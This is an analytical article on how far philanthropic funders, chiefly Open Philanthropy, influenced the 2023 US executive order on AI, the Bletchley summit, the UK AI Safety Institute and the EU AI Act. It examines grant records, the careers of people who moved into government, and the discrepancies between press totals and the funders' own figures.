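# How far philanthropically funded ideas and people shaped the AI policies of 2023

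## The four policy decisions of 2023 and the funders of earlier AI safety work

Between 30 October and 8 December 2023, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each took decisions on how to oversee the most capable artificial intelligence models. President Joe Biden signed an executive order. The British government hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park and turned a temporary taskforce into a standing AI Safety Institute. EU negotiators agreed on legal duties for companies that build general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT about a year earlier, on 30 November 2022.

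Well before ChatGPT, a small group of philanthropists was funding research, think tanks and fellowships on the dangers of advanced AI. Some of the people and ideas they supported were closely connected to the policy decisions of 2023, and admirers and critics have since argued about how much the funding influenced those decisions.

### What the governments decided

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. Its text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in the Federal Register, gives federal agencies eight principles to follow: safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international leadership. The argument about funding centres on a much narrower provision, which required companies to report to the government on the training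 and safety testing of models above a compute threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025), and a further order (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under Biden's order.

The summit at Bletchley Park followed on 1 and 2 November. Representatives of 28 countries, including China and the United States, and of the European Union signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration mentions fairness, bias and privacy, then warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A ministerial statement a week later, the UK Parliament's *Update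 on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), reported that companies had agreed to support independent testing of their next models and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science. It also acknowledged that participants had differed over which risks to prioritise. The declaration imposed no legal duties. It still stands, and New Zealand joined it in October 2024.

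A British taskforce with £100 million of public money supported the summit. The government had first presented the taskforce as a way to build national capability in AI, then directed it towards safety. In November 2023 it became the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers. The institute was not a regulator, and it would not certify systems as safe or decide whether companies could release them. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the taskforce's other work, which included finding uses for AI in public services, stayed in the science department. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), announced that the institute would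 be renamed the AI Security Institute, a name he thought better suited to its work on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, according to its own web page.

The European decision amended a draft law that was already under negotiation. The AI Act, as the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, regulated uses of AI according to their risk, an approach that fitted badly with models that have no fixed purpose. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes general-purpose AI as among the most controversial subjects of the final talks, which closed on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session. The compromise put duties on providers of general-purpose models and added heavier ones for models with "systemic risk", a class that the negotiators first defined by a compute threshold of 10^25 operations.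 The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

Of the four, only the EU rules now bind companies by law. The US reporting duty is gone, and the British institute began with voluntary access to models. But they shared a concern about losing control of AI that would have looked odd a few years before. The US order's definition of models of concern included those that could help an amateur make a biological weapon or evade human control through deception. The Bletchley Declaration mentions problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", and the British institute made loss of control one of its four testing priorities. As late as 2018, a House of Lords committee had concluded that the real risks of AI were far more mundane than superintelligent machines. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) recall that conclusion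 in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy written at the Centre for the Governance of AI. (The centre is funded by Open Philanthropy, the largest of the funders described below.) Official attention shifted between 2018 and 2023, and earlier philanthropy is one possible cause among several.

### Who paid for the earlier work

A handful of private donors were the first to fund AI safety work. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, traces the field to two organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to hasten the arrival of very capable AI, but by 2005 its staff had concluded that such a system might kill everyone, and they changed course. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study threats to human survival generally. Only a minority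 of either group had a technical background in AI, which critics have held against them. Their vocabulary still spread, and they were using "alignment", the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend, before the term appeared in the Bletchley Declaration.

Larger sums came in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark had co-founded. Another founder, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, has donated across the whole field. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the institute a very large gift. Unlike an ordinary foundation, the institute campaigns and lobbies under its own name. In March 2023 it published the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

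Open Philanthropy works more quietly and on a larger scale. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Under Holden Karnofsky it built up a programme on AI risk from about 2016 and soon became the field's main grantmaker, giving about $330 million by 2023, according to a figure cited by Campos and Schiff. It also made grants to the Future of Life Institute every year from 2015 to 2018, so the two are not separate sources of money.

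Most of these donors have some tie to effective altruism, a movement that took its name in Oxford in 2011 and seeks to do the most good possible with a given amount of money or working time. Many effective altruists give to global health or animal welfare. Others reason that human extinction would kill everyone now alive and also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come after, so even a small reduction in its probability is very valuable. This reasoning is called longtermism when it gives future generations a leading place in deciding what to do now. To those who also believe that AI is among the more likely causes of catastrophe and that few people are working on the problem, AI safety looks like a very effective use of money or time.

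Open Philanthropy explained why it funded policy work as well as engineering in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, an essay from the end of 2020. It was concerned with "transformative" AI, software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and it thought that norms, laws and institutions would help determine whether the change went well. It accepted that most grants might achieve nothing, provided that a few achieved a great deal.

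Open Philanthropy was much more nervous about doing harm. The essay's arithmetic shows why. A $1 million grant with a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 per cent chance of producing none has an expected value of 40 units, at a cost of $25,000 each. If 20 of those 60 percentage points represent a loss of 100 units, the expected value drops to 20 units, at $50,000 each. The essay argued that this sort of doubt was common in AI policy. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might allow countries with lower safety standards to take the lead. So at the end of 2020 Open Philanthropy said it had no concrete list of intermediate goals for policy. Instead, it paid for research, for advice and training for governments, and for the careers of people who shared its concern, along with some advocacy for the few aims it had settled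 on.

The funder paid for expertise more than for particular policy provisions, which makes its influence harder to trace than if it had funded work on a specific bill. Paying a scholar's salary in 2018 may have had some effect on a government's decision in 2023, but any such effect depended on the independent judgement of several people in between.

Smaller funds in the same circle also gave money. The Long-Term Future Fund made many modest grants to individuals and small groups, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed money that came largely from Jaan Tallinn. The FTX Future Fund spent freely in 2022 until the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed that November.

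Other foundations had been funding work on the harms that AI systems were already causing. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Open Society Foundations and Omidyar Network supported researchers and campaigners working on algorithmic discrimination, surveillance and privacy, and the treatment of workers. This tradition, usually called AI ethics, had already influenced governments before 2023. Campos and Schiff note that official AI strategies almost always contained long sections on ethics, and most of the eight principles in Biden's order are closer to the concerns of AI ethics than to worries about extinction. An account of philanthropic influence on the order that covers only Open Philanthropy omits donors with at least as obvious an interest in much of the text.

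The subject of a provision also does not show who funded the work behind it. Both communities want independent audits, and both worry about manipulation, privacy and lost jobs. Open Philanthropy's list of AI governance grants includes a 2016 grant to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group.

Ties between safety donors and AI companies make the donors' influence even harder to separate from the companies'. Musk helped to found OpenAI in the same year as his gift to the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Dario Amodei, who led safety research at OpenAI, left to start a rival, Anthropic. In May 2023 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and spoke of existential risk. They were repeating an argument that philanthropists had supported for years, but their companies also had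 a commercial stake in any new rules.

### Four questions about influence

Public debate tends to conflate four questions that need different evidence: whether people with philanthropic funding took part in the decisions, whether ideas from funded work appeared in the texts, whether the people or the ideas changed the outcome, and whether any of it was improper.

An older case, which Open Philanthropy's essay recounts at length as an inspiration, shows that a funded expert can help draft a law even when it is unclear whether the funding changed the outcome. In 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the spread of nuclear weapons. Ash Carter, who co-wrote its report on the Soviet arsenal, presented the findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting that Carnegie's president had arranged. Afterwards Carter stayed behind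 with three of the senators' aides to draft what became the Nunn-Lugar Act, which paid for the dismantling of thousands of warheads. Nunn later said that the report had an "astounding effect" on him and his colleagues. Yet Carter's own memoir, written with William Perry, says that the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when he briefed them. It is hard to say whether Congress would have passed much the same law without the foundations' money, and the essay leaves that question open.

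For 2023, participation is the easiest of the four to document, since grants, jobs and meetings leave records. Even so, people use the word "funded" too loosely. Ian Hogarth, the investor whom Sunak put in charge of the British taskforce, had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter in March, but that does not mean he received a grant.

Matching ideas to policy texts takes more care, because a match can have more than one explanation. The institute lobbied EU negotiators to treat "foundation models" and generative AI as kinds of general-purpose AI, and Gstrein and colleagues show that the final act does use general-purpose AI as its single category. The negotiators may have taken the institute's advice, or they may have wanted one flexible term and chosen it anyway.

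Whether the influence was proper is a separate question from how large it was. It depends on disclosure, conflicts of interest, and whether officials heard from people with other views. A concealed payment would be wrong even if it changed nothing. An openly funded study that changed a minister's mind might be the kind of work think tanks exist to do, though a critic could still object that one donor's priorities had crowded out everyone else's.

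The remaining question is whether the funded work changed the outcome, and three terms help to answer it. Contribution means being one of the causes of an outcome, whether or not the outcome depended on it. Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the funded work. Overdetermination means that several causes were each enough to produce the outcome, so removing any one of them would not have changed it.

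Suppose two neighbours push a stalled car off the road, and either could have done it alone. Both contributed, but neither had any counterfactual influence on whether the car moved, because the other would have moved it anyway. The result was overdetermined. If the car had been too heavy for one person, each neighbour's push would have been necessary, and it would make no sense to ask which of them deserved more than half the credit. Someone watching them push together could not tell which case it was, because they would not see whether either neighbour could have moved the car alone.

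Effective altruists are used to arguing in these terms. Campos and Schiff give the example of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Critics inside the movement say the money helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up a dangerous technology. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the sum elsewhere, at slightly different times, and that the grant at least bought a say in how the company approached safety. The two sides disagree about what other investors would have done in 2017 without the grant.

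## What grant records show

Open Philanthropy published the size of its grant to OpenAI, so both sides in the argument over OpenAI agree on that figure. The funder's database lists the recipient, amount, award date and stated purpose of each grant. Five recipients come up repeatedly in arguments about the AI policies of 2023. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began as a research group at Oxford. The Center for AI Safety organised the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the heads of leading AI companies signed in May 2023. RAND is a much older research organisation that also works under contract to the US government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

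The table gives the amounts in the latest available versions of the funder's entries.

| Recipient | Award date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55,000,000 over five years | Launch a think tank on security and emerging technology |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8,000,000 | General support |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38,920,000 over three years | General support, particularly for work on security and AI |
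| GovAI | May 2020 | $450,000 | General support |
| GovAI | December 2021 | $2,537,600 over two years | Research, and training for people entering the field |
| GovAI | September 2022 | $50,532 | Workshop on compute strategy |
| GovAI | May 2023 | $3,000,000 | General support |
| Fellowship later run by Horizon | January 2022 | $2,869,940 | Training and placements in AI or biosecurity policy |
| Center for AI Safety | November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
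| Center for AI Safety | October 2023 | $1,866,559 | Exit grant, about one year of running costs |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5,500,000 | Policy training programme and research fund |
| RAND | May 2023 | $14,000,000 | Biosecurity research and training |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10,500,000 | Policy training, graduate school, China research centre, research fund |

### Press totals and the funder's figures

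The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) puts Open Philanthropy's support for CSET between 2019 and 2021 at $97 million, but the three grants listed in Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* add up to $101.92 million. Someone most likely overlooked the smallest grant, the $8 million that Open Philanthropy awarded in January 2021. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, from the autumn of 2023, leaves out that grant and counts $55 million before CSET's launch and another $42 million in 2021, which add up to exactly $97 million. CSET announced in August 2021 that its total had passed $100 million.

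A smaller discrepancy remains over the August 2021 increase, which CSET put at $42 million and Open Philanthropy at $38.92 million. The reason is unclear, but the difference hardly affects the argument. The dates matter more, because Open Philanthropy made the awards between 2019 and 2021 but the money had to last until 2025. CSET therefore had much less than $97 million to spend in those three years.

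Two published totals for Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts to RAND are similar but count different gifts. Politico reported "more than $15 million", combining the April gift with a May biosecurity gift, which it put at $10 million. Senator Ted Cruz, in a letter to RAND on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024), put the total at $16 million by adding the April and October gifts and leaving out the biosecurity gift. Open Philanthropy has since listed the biosecurity gift at $14 million. On its current figures, the three gifts total $30 million, nearly twice what either Politico or Cruz reported.

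Some of that money may have been added later, because the funder revises old entries. Open Philanthropy once listed GovAI's May 2023 grant at $1.5 million, with a note that the amount had changed in March 2024. *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)*, on the website of Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, lists $3 million, with a note of another change in July 2024. So at least half of the $3 million dated May 2023 seems to have been added after all four policy decisions.

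The "nearly $3 million" that Politico linked to Horizon matches the $2,869,940 in Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. The fellowship still carried Open Philanthropy's name then, and the funder made grants directly to fellows and some of their host organisations. The funder's spokesman, Mike Levine, said Horizon's founders worked as consultants until they could set up their own legal entity. The sum is too high as a figure for AI fellows alone because it also covered biosecurity; the first fellow on Open Philanthropy's list went to the Center for Health Security.

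### What the funder wanted before 2023

Once a law has passed, a funder can easily describe an old grant as preparation for it. Statements from before 2023 are better evidence of intent, because the people who wrote them did not know which policies would follow.

When Open Philanthropy explained its CSET grant in 2019, it wrote that it expected more frequent demands for government action if AI kept advancing, and that it wanted officials to have good advice when those demands came. It thought people in national security focused too much on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can feed an arms race. It had already paid for outreach on *Technology Roulette*, a report in which Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, made the same argument.

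But the same document lists regulation among the grant's risks. Open Philanthropy worried that CSET, by drawing attention to AI and security, might bring about heavy government involvement in AI, which "could be premature and might be harmful at this time". It made the grant anyway, trusting CSET to communicate carefully. Given this worry, Open Philanthropy probably did not have the rules of 2023 in mind when it made the grant.

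Its aims for people were more definite. CSET's goals in 2019 included preparing staff and students for important roles in government, and by August 2021 it had former staff at the National Security Council, at the White House science office and in Congress. Open Philanthropy gave a similar reason for funding placements when it announced the technology fellowship. It expected US policy to shape AI and biotechnology, and wanted to help people gain experience of policy work. Politico found a version of the announcement from August 2022 that invited candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also said they need not hold any particular worldview. Levine and Horizon both said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk.

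One aim in the 2020 essay on AI governance is close to the substance of the later policies. Open Philanthropy wanted more work on ways to gain "high assurance" in advanced AI systems, or strong grounds for confidence that they will behave as intended, and more awareness of how difficult this is. It had funded two publications on the subject that year. The American, British and European measures include safety testing, which is a related idea. But the essay does not propose a compute threshold, a duty to report training runs or a government institute to test models.

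By the autumn of 2023, Open Philanthropy sounded less wary of regulation. Levine told Politico that rules on frontier models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic most, and so help smaller competitors. Critics of licensing expected the opposite. Open Philanthropy may have changed its mind because of its grantees' research, because of ChatGPT, or because politicians were going to regulate anyway.

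### Which grants came early enough

A grant cannot have caused work that was finished before anyone expected the money, so timing can rule out a claim of influence. If the work was finished later, that is only weak evidence that the grant caused it.

RAND staff contributed to the executive order, and Cruz connected that work with the gifts of 2023. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and became RAND's president that year. Jeff Alstott, who had worked with him there, also moved to RAND. Politico reported that Alstott emailed several members of the Omidyar Network a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI on 19 April 2023. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties.

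Open Philanthropy's first gift to RAND under Matheny also dates from April 2023. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records that Matheny chose to spend it on two new initiatives, a training programme and a research fund. The gift can hardly have paid for a proposal already circulating in Congress, and it did not bring Matheny to RAND. The funder cited his earlier work, including his time in the White House, as a reason for the gift.

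The April money could still have helped with the executive order, since RAND had six months in which to hire people or free existing staff to advise officials. RAND had slightly less time to use the biosecurity gift. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describes a $10.5 million grant, about two-thirds of the $16 million in Cruz's letter. That grant came in October, the month Biden signed the order, which was almost certainly too late to pay for any drafting. However, RAND might have spent money earlier because it expected the grant, and the award date doesn't show when Open Philanthropy first discussed it. The $6 million in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* came after July 2024, too late to affect the order.

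The funder's longer relationship with Matheny makes a stronger case for influence. In 2019 Open Philanthropy wrote that his leadership was a substantial part of the case for CSET and that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He did leave, and the funder renewed CSET's grant and later supported him at RAND. But before CSET he had run the US intelligence community's research agency, and Open Philanthropy chose him partly because officials already respected him. The grants added an institution and staff to that reputation.

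Grants to CSET and GovAI easily pass the timing test. CSET had produced more than 120 reports by August 2021. Open Philanthropy had supported Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, at Yale in 2017 and at Oxford in 2018, and GovAI then received about $3 million in grants from 2020 to 2022. The smallest of these, $50,532 for a workshop on compute strategy, may be the most interesting. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI*, a page on a site that collects grant data, dates it to September 2022, a year before governments began writing compute thresholds into policy. The grant was less than a thousandth the size of CSET's first award. The workshop's title doesn't show whether anyone there discussed thresholds, but the example is a reason not to rank grantees' influence by the size of their grants.

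The Center for AI Safety also received its main grant before the policies of 2023, six months ahead of its statement on extinction risk from AI. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* describes the centre's work as technical research and building the field of AI safety. The text of the later grant, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*, adds advocacy. By then Open Philanthropy was winding down its support, even though the centre had just helped bring the funder's main concern to wide public attention.

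The evidence is thinnest for the European Union. Open Philanthropy's list of AI governance grants up to the end of 2020 includes no organisation based in Brussels. The listed grants to the Future of Life Institute, which later lobbied on the AI Act, were all made before the European Commission proposed the Act. Any evidence of direct funding for the European debate would have to come from later grants or other donors.

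According to Campos and Schiff, Open Philanthropy and other major funders rapidly increased their policy grants after ChatGPT and the public warnings of 2023. A grant total that runs to the end of 2023 therefore includes both money that may have encouraged official interest in AI risk and money that this interest attracted.

### Other foundations and company lobbying

Ten foundations pledged $200 million for AI work around the time of the Bletchley summit. Biden had already signed his executive order on AI, so the pledge cannot explain the order, and it came too late to have much effect on the other decisions of that autumn. Because the pledge only promised future money, the proper comparison with Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk is what foundations such as Ford and MacArthur had already spent on AI ethics.

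Other foundations funded some of the same institutions. The Hewlett Foundation's grant record *Georgetown University* lists $2 million in November 2019 for CSET's programme on AI and cybersecurity, whose subjects included the risk of accidents. Ben Buchanan directed that programme before he went to the White House. Open Philanthropy's first grant to CSET was more than 27 times as large, so reports that it provided almost all of CSET's funding are fair. Even so, Buchanan's path into government did not depend on a single donor.

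Company lobbying budgets are a poor comparison for any of these grants. In the United States, a company discloses its total lobbying expenses each quarter and lists the subjects it raised, but it does not divide the money among them, so a large technology company's figure combines AI with tax, competition and much else. Most foundation grants for research and training do not appear in lobbying records. Some of the most valuable access, such as the AI company heads' meeting with Sunak, costs companies almost nothing.

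### What the records leave out

Even a complete list of Open Philanthropy's grants would miss much of the money. Many donors give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that makes grants on the donor's recommendation, so the tax filing names the charity instead of the donor. According to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of US tax filings, Horizon received $7.5 million in 2024 from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, both of which run such funds. In 2023, Levine would not tell Politico how much Open Philanthropy had given Horizon since the first cohort, and Horizon's director did not answer when asked what share of its funding still came from Open Philanthropy.

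Grants can also pass through an intermediary. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — AI Field Building* records that GovAI's December 2021 award went through the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Open Philanthropy lists its grant for an AI Safety Communications Centre under the Effective Ventures Foundation. Private investments do not count as grants. Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, a financial tie that critics consider at least as relevant as his philanthropy. Individuals can also make gifts without announcing them, and outsiders cannot estimate how many grants went unpublished.

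Even a published grant record may show little about what the money paid for. General support can go on salaries, rent or a report that nobody had planned when the funder approved the grant. The RAND gifts went further and left the spending to Matheny's discretion. CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, said in 2021 that flexible funding allowed his researchers to choose the most important topics. RAND's spokesman told Politico that strict guidelines prevented any funder from influencing its analysis. Both had an interest in saying so, and a grantee that hopes for renewal may avoid displeasing its funder without being told to. CSET had more reason to worry about this than RAND, because it had one dominant donor while RAND has many sources of income.

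The grant records show that these people and institutions had time to work on AI policy, and that the funder expected to like much of their work. Showing that the funder directed their conclusions would require other evidence, such as a condition in a grant agreement or a message asking for a particular provision. The Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. A researcher who feared an AI catastrophe before receiving a grant did not need to be told what to write, but the grant may have given her views a better chance of reaching the White House than those of an equally able colleague without one.

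## What career records show

Several people went from organisations that Open Philanthropy funded to the White House or the British taskforce, and their posts and dates are mostly public. It is harder to know whether the funding got them these posts, because most of them worked on AI or national security before a grant reached them.

### From CSET to the White House

Before Jason Matheny became CSET's first director, he ran the intelligence community's research agency and worked at Oxford University and the World Bank. Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, according to ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CSET in January 2019.

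In March 2021 Jason Matheny moved to the White House. According to CSET, he held three national security jobs there at once: deputy assistant to the president, deputy director of the science office and coordinator at the National Security Council. He left in June 2022. The *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), in the papers of a House committee, gives July 2022 as the month he took over RAND. He had been out of government for 16 months when Biden signed the executive order.

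Ben Buchanan, who had directed CSET's programme on AI and cybersecurity, was still there. He too had a career before CSET, including a postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard (Wilson Center, *Ben Buchanan*) and a 2017 book on cybersecurity (CSET, *Ben Buchanan*). Accounts of his time in the White House differ slightly. The Berkman Klein Center's *A Conversation with Ben Buchanan on National Security and AI Policy* lists him as special adviser for AI from 2021 to 2025, but this probably combines several jobs. The author note in Buchanan and Imbrie's *The New Fire* lists him as an assistant director of the science office. The host of *International AI Policy* (2024), an event held by the Washington think tank CSIS, said that he had been a director at the National Security Council before he became special adviser. Buchanan's co-author Andrew Imbrie, another CSET fellow, took leave to work at the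 State Department.

Jeff Alstott left Biden's White House for RAND before April 2023, when he circulated his licensing proposal. He told recipients that it was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesman said he did so because the proposal was unfinished. That September, Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risk, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from him and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Romney's remark is some evidence that a RAND expert affected a senator's view, but it doesn't show an effect on executive orders, which senators don't write.

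### Who paid for borrowed staff

Matheny hired Buchanan into the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, according to documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act and reported in April 2026. The law allows a university or non-profit to lend an employee to a federal agency for a limited period, under a written agreement, while keeping that person on its payroll. Georgetown University continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month.

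Under this arrangement, taxpayers rather than Open Philanthropy paid for Buchanan's work. The documents also support part of the critics' case, since they show a former CSET director using his office to bring in a former CSET colleague. The Examiner reports no message in which a donor asked either man for a policy. Its main example of Buchanan's influence is the restriction on selling advanced chips to China, which is separate from the measures of autumn 2023.

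Buchanan told the paper that he had complied with every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He pointed out that President Trump had also used the act to hire AI experts. His statement answers the accusation that he was working for somebody else, but not the broader question of whether CSET had influenced his thinking.

Senator Ted Cruz made a broader accusation in 2024 in letters to four agencies. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published the one to the National Science Foundation. Cruz noted that agencies claimed to have completed all of the executive order's tasks for its first 180 days, yet had hired only 150 people into AI roles. He suspected that borrowed staff had done much of the work. Outsiders cannot easily check, because agencies do not have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office. On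 this point, Cruz had good reason to ask for the names of borrowed staff and the agreements covering their assignments.

Other parts of Cruz's letter are weaker. He wrote that the act let agencies obtain talent "at no cost", but also that the science foundation had asked for money to help support 1,630 such positions, a number that suggests the practice is ordinary. He relied on a New York Post article for the claim that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council and two departments. He then concluded that large AI companies were directing policy from the inside, which treats a philanthropist with a stake in one company as if he represented the whole industry. One of the officials he named, Tantum Collins of the National Security Council, did have a separate tie to a company, having spent five years at Google DeepMind. Most of the letter also concerns people who carried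 out the order after Biden had signed it.

The precedent Cruz cited came from a different part of the AI debate. Politico reported in 2022 that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was using the act to fund his associates' jobs in the White House science office. The office was then working on algorithmic discrimination, a main concern of the AI ethics community.

### The Horizon fellows

Horizon's fellows raise the question of payment more directly, because grant money covers their salaries. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* counted more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who were leading work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing scheme for advanced AI, and his fellow had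 come straight from OpenAI. Others worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. (Politico attributed the whole arrangement to the 1970 act, including the posts in Congress. Cruz's letter describes the act only as a way of placing people in federal agencies.)

Open Philanthropy told applicants on its website that they could draft legislation and educate members of Congress. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not do either on subjects in which their backers had an interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Both men were concerned about Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its AI policy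 grants, sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy and did not assign fellows to offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said it had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic.

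The fellows' work seems to have varied a good deal. Photographs show at least two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. An aide at the Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the senator's fellow was working on the licensing plan. Offices have reason to play down the influence of outside staff, but Politico did not identify a clause that a fellow had written.

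Congressional fellows also do little to explain an order that came from the White House. The fellows in the three departments were closer to the order, but working in a department that large does not show that a fellow saw a draft.

### The British taskforce

Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce published its senior appointments as it made them. The table draws on its first two progress reports, issued on 7 September and 30 October 2023.

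| Person | Role in 2023 | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Technology founder and investor |
| Ollie Ilott | Director | Civil servant from the prime minister's private office |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board | Co-founder of Entrepreneur First, which invests in start-ups |
| Yoshua Bengio | Adviser | Montreal professor and Turing Award winner |
| Paul Christiano | Adviser | Alignment Research Center; earlier OpenAI |
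| Matt Collins, Anne Keast-Butler, Alex van Someren | Advisers | National security posts in government |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Adviser | Family doctor and leader of a medical body |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | Oxford machine learning professor |
| David Krueger | Helped to plan the research programme | Cambridge machine learning professor |
| Jade Leung | Research team | Governance lead at OpenAI |
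| Rumman Chowdhury | Research director | Humane Intelligence; earlier Twitter's AI ethics team |

Ian Hogarth, an investor, and Ilott, a civil servant, ran the taskforce, and neither came from an organisation that the AI safety donors had built. Hogarth had founded the concert service Songkick and the venture fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on AI since 2018. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (June 2023). Ilott had led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team.

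Politico wrote that researchers tied to effective altruism "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. The table does not support this for the taskforce's leadership, but it is closer to the truth for the technical experts. Christiano and Krueger had strong ties to safety donors. The taskforce's first researchers included people from DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety groups: the Center for AI Safety (an Open Philanthropy grantee), Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The taskforce did not publish how many came from each organization.

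Looking only at a person's last employer can also miss an earlier connection. Leung, for instance, came from OpenAI but had earlier written a doctoral thesis on AI governance at the University of Oxford, where GovAI began.

Shortly before the Bletchley summit, The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, looked into four of these people: Christiano, Clifford, Bengio and Krueger. It reported that when Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI in 2017, Christiano worked at OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a home with Karnofsky. Karnofsky later advised Christiano's research centre, which had received extensive funding from groups tied to effective altruism. The Citizens asked why the government had not chosen people with a different outlook.

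Byline Times' investigation grouped very different connections under a single charge. It objected that DeepMind's founders had invested in Clifford's company, which has nothing to do with philanthropy. Bengio's institute in Montreal had received an Open Philanthropy grant, but Google had given it several times as much. The resulting article, *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, said that Krueger had "personally received" about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. At least some of that was ordinary research funding. Open Philanthropy describes one of the grants as four years of support for his machine learning research at Cambridge. The government department did not answer Byline Times' questions, so readers had only the taskforce's assurance that the department's usual rules on conflicts of interest applied.

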